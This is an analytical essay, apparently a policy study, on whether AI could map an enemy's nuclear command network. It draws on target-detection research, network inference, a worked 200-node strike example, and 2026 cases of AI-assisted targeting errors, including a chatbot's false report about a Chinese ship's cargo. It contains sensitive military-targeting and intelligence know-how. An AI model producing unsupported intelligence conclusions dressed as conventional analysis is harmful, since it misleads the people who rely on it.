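Software could find large, distinctive military sites by 2017, when Marcum and colleagues used a neural network to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. The network cut the area that people had to inspect to about 135 square kilometres. They checked the roughly 2,100 candidates in about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than an unaided search. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, trained a better network on 101 sites elsewhere in China. It shortened the list to 354 candidates, including all 16 known sites. Searching each candidate for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles then cut the error rate by more than 85 per cent.

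The same team explained why a high accuracy score can mislead. A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time would still make about 88,000 errors when scanning 10,000 square kilometres in small overlapping squares, because the scan requires nearly nine million judgements. When the target is rare, most alarms are false unless the detector is extraordinarily good. Nuclear-relevant nodes are also rare, so any attempt to identify them faces the same problem.

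In recent studies, the accuracy of software that recognises targets in radar images varies greatly with the test. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radio echoes, so it works at night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software mainly on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and scores are now close to perfect. Ramirez (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, reports 98 per cent accuracy in identifying fine details of the targets.

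In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) investigated where such scores come from. A modern image-recognition network scored 99.1 per cent on MSTAR. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network on the strip of ground that remained. It still identified the right vehicle from the ground alone 73.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 10 per cent.

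This shortcut fails when the background changes. Shaya repeated the test on a newer set of radar images, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Accuracy was 90.8 per cent when the training and test images came from the same scenes, but fell to 22.8 per cent when the network was trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones. Hiding the background raised that to 30.8 per cent, and the best published score on comparable images is 33.6 per cent. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem either. Average accuracy also fell from 57 to 26 per cent as the gap between the test viewing angle and the nearest training angle grew from 15 to 45 degrees.

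In one of Shaya's smaller experiments, the training data included the test angle for most vehicle types but left it out for a few. At the 45-degree gap, the network recognised those few only 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when the training data left out that angle for every type. It misclassified most of them as types it had been trained on from that angle. A classifier trained on many ordinary radio relays and very few nuclear ones could fail in the same way, by labelling a nuclear relay as a common conventional type. A commander would then mistake a nuclear-relevant node for a legitimate target.

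Detectors for ordinary video also struggle with military scenes they have not trained on. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify the type of vehicle. The best scored 29.3 per cent on average precision, which combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. On a stricter version of this measure, none scored above 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air.

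These figures probably understate what a well-funded military can do. The scoring sometimes penalised a detector for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box it drew. The detectors were also mostly compact models built for speed, and none had trained on military images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial, and an intelligence agency has far more of the necessary images than a university. But these images are expensive to collect and label even when nobody is hiding anything. The vehicle dataset that Shaya used took nearly two years to build, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced it.

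Analysts had a similar argument in 2019 about mobile missile launchers. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson wrote that too few pictures of launchers existed for software to tell them from commercial trucks. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that spies, satellites and drones would supply more data, analysts would check what the software found, and knowledge of the enemy's doctrine would narrow the search. He added that outsiders cannot judge how good the secret training data are. His reply is fair when the task is to find an object, because somebody can take another picture and look. Most important command nodes are also bigger than a truck, and many of them cannot move.

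### Working out the links

Photographs seldom show which sites exchange messages. An agency that can read the enemy's messages may learn this directly, but militaries encrypt them, so researchers have looked for methods that need only the timing of transmissions.

Martin, Pryer and Zanetti developed such a method in *Wireless Network Topology Inference* (2025), with partial funding from Britain's defence laboratory. Sensors record when each radio transmits but not whom it is addressing. If radio B often transmits just after radio A, the two may be linked. But a busy radio will often transmit just after A by coincidence, so the method counts how often B follows A and subtracts the number expected from B's overall level of activity. The pairs with the largest remainders are the most likely to be linked.

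The method worked reasonably well in a simulated network of 25 radios surrounded by 100 sensors. It did worse with 50 radios and 150 sensors, partly because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of radios, while the number of real links grows roughly in proportion to the number of radios. Many of the links it wrongly inferred were between radios that communicated through a third radio. The estimate still preserved the network's backbone.

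A commander trying to spare nuclear forces needs more than the backbone. The mathematical guarantee behind the method depends heavily on the quietest node. Other things being equal, the observation time that ensures a good estimate grows with

(busiest node's share of traffic) ÷ (quietest node's share of traffic)²

If the quietest node becomes ten times quieter, the time sufficient for the method to work rises a hundredfold, though it may succeed sooner. The method cannot detect a link that nobody uses, so Martin and colleagues note that their estimate can be good overall and still miss individual links. *Network Topology Inference based on Timing Meta-Data* (2022) describes missed signals as an open problem that can significantly reduce accuracy.

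Another approach, link prediction, fills gaps in a network that analysts partly know. *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (2026) defines it as inferring missing or future links from the structure of the existing network. Some of the simplest methods count the neighbours that two nodes have in common. *A Hybrid TGN-SEAL Model for Dynamic Graph Link Prediction* (2026) classes these methods as heuristics. For example, two people with eight friends in common probably know each other.

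That rule can fail badly in a chain of command. Suppose a headquarters controls six battalions, which do not talk to one another, and an analyst has found its links to five of them. Those five all share the headquarters as a neighbour, so the rule wrongly predicts that they are linked to one another. The undiscovered link between the headquarters and the sixth battalion gets a score of zero, because the two have no neighbour in common. More sophisticated methods can learn to recognise hierarchies, but they too have less information to use when few of a node's neighbours are linked to each other.

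How well algorithms find missing links depends heavily on the type of network. The best broad measurements come from *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks*, in which Singh, Van Kleunen and Clauset (2025) hid a random fifth of the links in 550 real networks and tested how well six algorithms could find them. One measure, AUC, is the chance that an algorithm ranks a random missing link above a random unlinked pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The most accurate algorithm by this measure averaged 0.98 on social networks and 0.79 on technological ones.

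A score of 0.79 makes the result seem more useful than it would be in practice. Singh and colleagues also measured the share of an algorithm's most confident guesses that were right. The best algorithms averaged 94 per cent on social networks but only 34 per cent on technological ones. In a network of 200 nodes with 400 links, 80 of them hidden, 19,580 pairs have no visible link, so a random guess would be right about once in 245 tries. An algorithm that gets a third of its top guesses right does far better than chance but still proposes two false links for every real one.

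These algorithms used only the pattern of links. An intelligence agency would also know antenna types, frequencies and locations, and Singh and colleagues note that such attributes can improve prediction substantially. But they hid links at random, and real gaps in intelligence are seldom random. He, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested 20 patterns of missing links on 250 networks in *Link Prediction Accuracy on Real-World Networks Under Non-Uniform Missing Edge Patterns* and found that the algorithms' performance varied significantly with the pattern.

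The nearest public data on secret organisations come from terrorist cells and gangs. Boudourides (2026), in *Missing Links in Public Email and Covert Networks*, randomly hid about 30 per cent of the known connections in six such networks and tested how well two simple rules could identify them. The better rule scored an AUC of 0.90 on the cell behind the 2005 Bali bombing, but 0.58, little better than guessing, on the cell behind the Christmas Eve bombings of 2000. The networks had between 9 and 50 members, and investigators had reconstructed them from incomplete records. These networks are a poor stand-in for a national command system, but the spread of scores suggests that success on one network is a poor guide to success on another.

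### Judging what a node is for

Node classification means predicting the role of every node in a network from the few whose roles an analyst already knows. Many researchers use graph neural networks for this. The software describes each node with a list of numbers representing features such as its antenna type, transmission frequency and traffic volume. It then mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. After two rounds of mixing, the numbers for a relay also reflect sites two links away. From the nodes whose roles are known, the software learns which combinations of numbers go with which role.

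The simplest version of this method averages over a node's neighbours, so it works best when linked nodes tend to have the same role. It can misclassify shared nodes, such as a relay that serves thirty air-defence units and one nuclear missile brigade. About 97 per cent of that relay's neighbours are conventional, so averaging would make the relay look conventional too. A model trained on enough labelled examples could learn that one link to a missile brigade outweighs thirty conventional links, but only if analysts had already found that link.

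Images can establish and confirm a node's location, but they can't show whether it is nuclear-relevant, because that depends on what would happen if the node were lost. Suppose a nuclear headquarters can reach a missile brigade through either a radio relay or a buried cable. Losing the relay does limited harm while the cable works, but if an earlier strike has cut the cable, the relay is the only way to send a launch order. A map that gives each node a fixed label can't show this difference, so a good map would have to estimate the effect of losing nodes in combination. A network of 200 nodes has 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million possible groups of three.

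Roles can also change while the buildings stay the same, as Acton's example of Russia's early-warning satellites showed. An army can reassign a headquarters from conventional to nuclear duties with a change of orders and a few new staff officers. In 2023, McDonnell and colleagues drew a related distinction between image recognition, which they called a perfect fit for AI, and tasks they considered too complex or too hard to reduce to a form that software can solve. General-purpose models have become far more capable since then, so we can no longer safely assume that those tasks are too complex, but the facts about what each site does are still difficult to obtain.

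Analysts sometimes try to infer a node's role from its position, assuming that important nodes sit at the centre of a network. *The Game is the Game* (2025), a study of roles in a criminal network, warns that missing data are likely to alter the centrality scores of individual nodes. The researchers tested the size of this effect by adding possible unobserved links at random, recalculating every score and ranking the members again. Analysts could run the same check on a map of a command network. If a relay appears to serve nuclear forces in only some plausible versions of the network, a commander should see that uncertainty instead of a firm label.

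Some functions are still easy to identify. An early-warning radar is huge and faces the direction missiles would come from. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI could monitor nuclear-related activity such as the construction of new facilities, unusual vehicle movements and concentrations of key personnel. They were writing about warning of an attack, but the same clues could reveal a site's purpose. A capable model could also compare budgets, engineering papers, job advertisements and decades of military writing, which would take a team of analysts years.

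AI would add least at the most obvious sites, such as Russian early-warning radars, whose purpose American planners already know. A map would be more useful for relays, switching centres, cable junctions and secondary headquarters, whose purpose is hard to tell from the outside, but these are also the nodes for which there is the least evidence.

### What the data leave out

Labelled examples are scarce. A country might have only a few dozen nodes with a known nuclear role, and an analyst cannot add examples from another country that organises its forces differently. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, expect developers of nuclear applications to supplement real data with simulations. For example, engineers can estimate the launch signature of a little-tested missile from the physics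 of rocket combustion. They cannot use physics in the same way to predict which headquarters a general would use if the main one were destroyed. A simulation of the enemy's command system would have to assume how that system is structured, and the classifier would then learn those assumptions. Hruby and Miller also warn of "brittle failure", in which a system fails catastrophically in conditions its training did not cover.

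Better software can extract more from weak evidence, but some command links may leave no evidence to analyse. The most informative messages may be sent only in a nuclear alert or in rare exercises. If a link is used for one exercise a year, on an unpredictable date, an agency that listens for 30 days has about an 8 per cent chance of catching it. No amount of peacetime listening will detect a link reserved for a real alert, or a spare transmitter that stays switched off. A buried cable emits little that a distant sensor could pick up, and a photograph taken after the trench has been filled may show nothing.

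The absence of nuclear messages is also easy to misread. *In the Shadow of Silence* (Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen, 2025), a study of missing data in criminal and terrorist networks, describes experiments in which people noticed and remembered evidence that was present more readily than evidence that was absent. An analyst who has recorded a thousand air-defence messages at a relay and no nuclear ones may conclude that the relay is conventional. The recordings show only that it carried no recognisable nuclear traffic while someone was listening.

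War then changes the network. Commanders reroute messages around damaged relays, move to backup headquarters and borrow civilian lines. AI may speed this up. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that software could restore a damaged nuclear command system by finding and connecting stand-in links from military, commercial or allied networks. That would help stability by making the system more resilient, but it would also make the attacker's map out of date. A commercial switching centre with no nuclear role on Monday could be carrying orders to nuclear forces by Wednesday. The attacker's own strikes would cause many of these changes, so the map would lose accuracy fastest in the most heavily bombed areas.

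Some nodes will be missing from the map altogether. Januar and colleagues assume in their models that analysts have identified every member of a network, and they call the problem of missing members intractable. Standard link prediction has the same limitation, since it can propose a new connection between two known sites but will not reveal a bunker that nobody has found. All of these gaps would exist without any deception, and states also hide nuclear assets deliberately.

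The last gap is the lack of ground truth, meaning a trustworthy set of correct answers. Researchers can score a vehicle classifier because they have a record of what each test vehicle was. The attacking side has no complete list of the enemy's nuclear-relevant nodes, and if it had one, it would not need the classifier. Analysts could test the software on the nodes they are sure about, but the result would be imprecise. If it found 18 of 20 known nodes, its measured recall would be 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The estimate would also probably be too high, because the nodes analysts already know about tend to be easier to identify.

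A government could test the software better on its own command system, where it knows the right answers, using only the sort of data an enemy might collect. If the software could not find American nuclear nodes this way, it would deserve little trust in China. Success would be weaker evidence that it would work there. Shaya's network scored 96.8 per cent on new images from the scenes it had trained on but 22.8 per cent on unfamiliar scenes, and command systems may differ more between countries than car parks do from one another. War would not provide a clean test either, because destroying a relay does not reveal what it was used for, and a frightened reaction in the enemy's capital could have many causes. In earlier wars, AI-assisted target information has sometimes been wrong about much simpler things.

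### A network of 200 nodes

In a hypothetical enemy network of 200 nodes, 20 are nuclear-relevant. The attacker has a fairly good classifier with a recall of 90 per cent, so it flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2. Its false-positive rate is 10 per cent, so it also flags 18 of the 180 other nodes. The commander receives 36 flagged nodes, half of them wrongly flagged, and 164 unflagged nodes, including the 2 that the classifier missed.

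The share of false flags depends on how rare the nuclear-relevant nodes are. If the network had 2,000 nodes but still only 20 nuclear-relevant ones, the same classifier would flag 18 of those correctly and 198 other nodes wrongly, so about one flag in twelve would be right.

Suppose the commander strikes 60 of the original 200 nodes. If the commander has no map and chooses at random, the expected number of nuclear-relevant hits is 60 × 20/200 = 6. If the commander chooses at random from only the 164 unflagged nodes, 2 of which are nuclear-relevant, the expected number falls to 60 × 2/164, or about 0.7, a reduction of nearly nine-tenths.

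The strikes have about a 60 per cent chance of hitting at least one of the two missed nodes. Of the 164 unflagged nodes, 104 are not struck, so the first missed node escapes with probability 104/164. If it does, the second escapes with probability 103/163. Both therefore escape about 40 per cent of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of recall, with 60 strikes and the same false-positive rate.

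| Recall | Nuclear-relevant nodes missed | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | – | 6.0 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 10 | 3.5 | 99% |
| 70% | 6 | 2.1 | 93% |
| 90% | 2 | 0.7 | 60% |
| 95% | 1 | 0.4 | 37% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the map fails to identify even one node that serves nuclear forces, the chance of hitting that node is more than one in three. With two such nodes, the commander could make only eight strikes before the chance of hitting at least one of them passed 10 per cent. A large campaign therefore needs a far better map than a small one.

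Whether 60 per cent is a bad result depends on what alarms the enemy. If the loss of any nuclear-relevant node could start a crisis, the map cuts the danger by less than half. But Talmadge worried that China would see several losses in the same week as a campaign against its nuclear forces. The map cuts the chance of hitting two or more nuclear-relevant nodes from over 99 per cent to about 13 per cent. If leaders can tolerate one loss but not several, even this imperfect map is a large improvement.

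An attacker could try to miss fewer nuclear-relevant nodes by flagging more nodes overall. Suppose a more cautious setting raises recall to 95 per cent and the false-positive rate to 30 per cent. The classifier then misses only one nuclear-relevant node but flags 73 nodes. If the commander still wants 60 targets, they must come from the 127 unflagged nodes, so the chance of hitting the missed node is 60/127, or 47 per cent. That is better than 60 per cent, but the improvement is limited because the same number of bombs falls on a smaller group of nodes. The commander would reduce the risk more by also accepting fewer targets.

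Human review is better at correcting false alarms than at finding missed nuclear nodes, which matter more for escalation. Analysts who check the 36 flagged nodes may clear most of the 18 false ones and return them to the target list. But the two missed nodes are among the 164 that the software did not flag, so analysts would have to examine all of those as well to find them. Kallenborn's argument that people can verify what AI finds is therefore much stronger when the goal is to find launchers than when it is to avoid nuclear nodes.

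The example has so far assumed random targets, but a competent attacker would choose the nodes that matter most to the enemy's conventional operations, and a shared node may be one of them. Suppose each nuclear-relevant node has a 70 per cent chance of being valuable enough to make the list of 60, unless the classifier flags it. Without the map, the attacker would expect to hit 14 nuclear-relevant nodes. With the map, the expected number falls to 1.4, but the chance of hitting at least one is 91 per cent, higher than with random targets.

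The risk could also be lower if the software misses mostly obscure backup relays that no commander would bother to bomb. Each might have only a 10 per cent chance of making the target list, and the chance of hitting at least one of two would be 19 per cent. Analysts also study the most valuable sites hardest, which should reduce errors there. But a hub that carries heavy air-defence traffic and an occasional nuclear message is both an attractive target and easy to mistake for purely conventional. An agency should therefore measure recall separately for the nodes its commanders most want to hit, since recall could be 90 per cent across the whole network but much lower on the target list.

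## What has happened when AI-assisted target information was wrong?

In 2026 the US military made two mistakes while using AI to process intelligence for its war with Iran. On the first day of the war, it hit a school that its records listed as part of a military base. Later that spring, it prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot was wrong about its cargo. Neither mistake involved a nuclear command system, but both began with a wrong belief about what something was for, as would many errors in a map of command nodes.

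### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. Donald Trump suggested that Iran might have fired them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that eight munitions experts who reviewed a video thought it showed a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy uses, hitting a building near the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

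Reported death tolls from the Minab strike differ. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), published in March, gives Iran's figure at the time as at least 168.

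The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door. A New York Times analysis, cited in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), found that a fence went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, so some of the target data was about ten years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the school as military. According to Just Security, officers at US Central Command reportedly used that entry to produce coordinates without checking it against recent images.

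The military had several chances to catch the mistake. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder. HuffPost Greece (Sgourdou, 2026) cites a July 2026 CNN report that military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database. The school also had a website and social media accounts, Air Force Times noted, so a web search would have found it.

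### What part did AI play?

Much of the campaign ran through Palantir's software platform, the Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, suggests targets and helps planners choose weapons. Critics quickly blamed it for the strike on the school, but Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, disagreed. Former officers told him that the base was probably on a list of fixed targets people had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped find unknown or moving ones. Officials also told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike, according to Gizmodo.

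Later reporting gave AI a larger role. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan's (2026) newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an internal review. They listed overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, so the article's headline overstates its evidence.

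These accounts may all be true. If people had entered the base in the database years earlier, Maven could have recommended it from that entry, passing on a human mistake and perhaps making it look better supported than it was. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but that such systems amplify existing failures.

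Accounts also differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder repeats reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. In April, Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on Maven's performance in the war. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir had since said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

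The Pentagon opened an investigation in March that might settle the question, but it has not published the findings. By July it had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to CNN reporting summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still secret on 26 November, O'Connor wrote.

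### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times what it could have managed before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. If planners misidentify one target in a thousand at any pace, a day with 100 targets has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and a day with 1,000 targets has a 63 per cent chance. To strike ten times as many targets without raising the daily risk, planners would have to cut their error rate to one in 10,000.

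Striking a fixed list of targets faster doesn't increase the total number of mistakes, but it brings them closer together and leaves less time to learn from the first before making the second. That matters for nuclear escalation because Talmadge worried that China would suffer several alarming losses in the same week. An attacker who hit three shared nodes in one night might have no chance to notice the pattern, let alone explain it.

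Haste alone probably doesn't explain Minab. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally have rechecked such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours to review, or two long days for about ten analysts. Reviewers who saw a building listed as military, next to a real base, had little reason to doubt the listing. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI could speed up this kind of error if it merely copied existing practice.

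Lewis also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The same is probably true of features that protect an enemy's nuclear command system. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that militaries were using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Software built for that purpose will not warn a commander about a shared relay unless someone has asked for that warning and supplied the data it needs.

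### The repairs to Maven

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

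The changes are some of the best evidence for the optimists, since they use AI to check targets as well as find them. Albergotti argues that software would have been unlikely to make the original mistake, because new walls and a separate entrance were visible from above and a program can compare old and new images of every site on a list. People seldom have time to do this. If the changes work, a future version of Maven might catch an error like the one at Minab.

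An image comparison tool would have a harder time with a nuclear relay than with a school, which has pupils, a playground and a website, and which nobody is trying to hide. Such a tool works best when a change of use alters the building, as it did in Minab, but a relay can take on a nuclear role with no visible change.

The repairs also only partly fix the original fault. Maven still can't correct the military's official databases by itself, so a person must act on each warning, and the analyst's 2019 note shows how easily that step can fail. Secrecy could make this problem worse for nuclear nodes, because intelligence agencies tend to restrict what they know about an enemy's nuclear command system to a small group, which may not include the planner choosing targets for an air campaign.

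### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) revealed the second mistake. During the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to intercept the ship, and armed personnel were getting ready to board with military aircraft already in the air, according to the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

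The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the analyst produced it. The analyst questioned a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI to write up this conclusion in the format military readers expect.

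That second step seems to have helped the error go unnoticed. Schuler notes that the document's familiar format apparently made the analysis look like conventional intelligence work to the officers who received it. The military also had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Just before the operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". The sources did not explain what prompted the closer examination.

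The story comes only from CNN, which cites four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The claim that the incident nearly started a war is one source's opinion. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China could have responded in many ways without fighting.

In the two errors of 2026, planners missed the protected use of a school in Minab, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship had a nuclear connection. The false alarm was caught in time, perhaps because such a dramatic claim about a Chinese vessel prompted a second check, while the school was one entry among a thousand and nothing about it seemed unusual. On a map of command nodes, labelling a nuclear-relevant relay as ordinary is the more dangerous error and also the harder one to notice.

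The ship also shows that a nuclear label does not always make commanders hold back. Here it was the reason for sending the aircraft.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. It can lead people to act on a computer's wrong answer, or to overlook a problem because the computer has not flagged it. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the ship a textbook example.

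That seems right for the analyst, but less clearly right for everyone else in the chain. Officials reportedly discovered that AI had helped write the report only when they investigated it, so earlier readers may have thought they were trusting a colleague. A warning to be sceptical of AI would not have helped readers who didn't know it had been used. They might have been helped by a rule that every report must state where AI was used and link each claim to the original intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source.

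Minab may be an example of the other form, in which reviewers were less careful because the system flagged no problem. The reported overreliance on AI fits that reading, but without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers trusted Maven or just the database. Keating also cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. According to that reporting, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. If that is accurate, people may not check a system's output even when they know its error rate.

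This is a problem for the optimists' case, because people tend to stop checking a map that is usually right. Suppose a map misses 10 per cent of nuclear-relevant nodes and careful analysts catch half of those misses, leaving 5 per cent undetected. If the analysts come to trust the map and catch only a tenth of its misses, 9 per cent go undetected. With analysts this trusting, a better map that missed only 6 per cent would still leave 5.4 per cent undetected, slightly more than the old map with careful analysts.

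### The embassy in Belgrade

Militaries made mistakes of this kind long before they used AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit the building they were aimed at, but the Central Intelligence Agency had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. The real headquarters was a few hundred metres away.

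George Tenet, the agency's director, explained the error to a congressional committee that July. An intelligence officer had the procurement agency's street address but no map that showed it, so he estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets. Tenet called this method wholly unsuitable for choosing a bombing target. The embassy had moved to its new site in 1996, but the databases that planners used to avoid diplomatic buildings still listed the old address. Another officer expressed doubts to colleagues before the strike that it was the right building, but nobody with the power to stop the strike acted on them.

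The Belgrade strike closely resembled the one in Minab. In both cases, an old record did not show what the building had become, an analyst's doubts had no effect, and an accurate weapon hit the building its operators had targeted. In Belgrade, an officer had also made a false inference by guessing the building's location from an address. The chatbot similarly drew its conclusion about the ship's cargo from thin evidence, but it worked faster and wrote up the result more neatly.

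Belgrade also shows why adding reviewers may not help. If three reviewers work independently and each catches 70 per cent of errors, only 2.7 per cent of errors get past all three. But if all three rely on the same database and it is wrong, the second and third add almost nothing. AI could provide an independent check, for example by comparing new satellite images with the database, but an AI tool that relies on the database would miss the same errors as the reviewers.

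China's reaction to the bombing is more relevant to escalation than anything in the two cases from 2026. The United States apologised and later paid compensation, but Beijing never fully accepted that the bombing was an accident, and many Chinese people found it hard to believe that the world's best-equipped military had used an outdated map. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended talks on arms control and human rights. The American reputation for precision made an honest explanation harder to believe, and an attacker known to have an AI-built map of China's command network would find it even harder to persuade Beijing that it had hit a nuclear headquarters by mistake.

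The crisis stayed diplomatic, but that is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond in wartime to losing a command node shared by conventional and nuclear forces. China was not at war with the United States, and the embassy played no part in controlling China's nuclear forces.

### What nobody has counted

Famous failures are a poor basis for judging AI targeting, because one notorious mistake among thousands of strikes gives no usable error rate. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, and *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes. Most correct identifications never make the news, and neither does a case in which an officer took a school off the target list because of the software's output. Many errors also go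 unreported, such as the bombing of an empty warehouse that planners mistook for a barracks.

There is also no good comparison with people working alone. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data reported in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are old for such a fast-changing technology, and they measure object recognition rather than the ability to judge what a building is used for. Albergotti compares the debate to the one over self-driving cars, which can cause terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers on average. But car safety can be measured by counting crashes and miles driven, and targeting errors are harder to measure.

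Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tried to compare civilian harm in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the American military introduced Maven's image recognition there. He found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm, and reports that harm increased. This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year and the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified. The military may not have the records for a better study. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* reports that after an official praised AI's role in American strikes on Iraq in February 2024, Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved.

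In one of Shabibi's cases, an AI tool made a correct detection that may have contributed to a mistaken attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

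None of these cases involved mapping a nuclear command system, and outsiders would be much less likely to learn of a mistake in that kind of mapping. Reporters investigating the strike on the school in Minab had bodies, satellite images and video of a missile as evidence. If an American bomb destroyed a relay that secretly served China's nuclear forces, only Chinese officials would be certain to know, and they would have good reason not to disclose it.

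## How would concealment and deception affect the map?

A government hides its nuclear command system because an enemy who could find all of it might try to destroy it at the start of a war. An enemy who wants to spare the system needs the same information about where its nodes are and what they do. The government hides the nodes from both because it can't know in advance which enemy it will face, and a restrained enemy may change its mind during the war.

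If a state hides a nuclear command headquarters, an enemy who wants to disarm the state can't find the headquarters to bomb it. But hiding it can backfire when the enemy is trying to avoid nuclear targets. If the headquarters is inside what looks like an ordinary telephone exchange, aircraft sent to bomb the exchange will destroy the headquarters by mistake.

### Ways of hiding a node

Concealment can cause both kinds of error in a map: missed nuclear-relevant nodes and false alarms.

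Radio silence mostly causes the map to miss nodes. A headquarters that keeps its radios off until a nuclear alert gives a listener nothing to record, so it looks the same as a building with no nuclear role.

Mobility causes both errors at once. If a truck-mounted command post leaves a forest for a nearby village, an outdated map will still mark the forest as off-limits and leave the village open to attack. If the trucks move every six hours and analysts need a day to update the map, the map will be wrong almost all the time.

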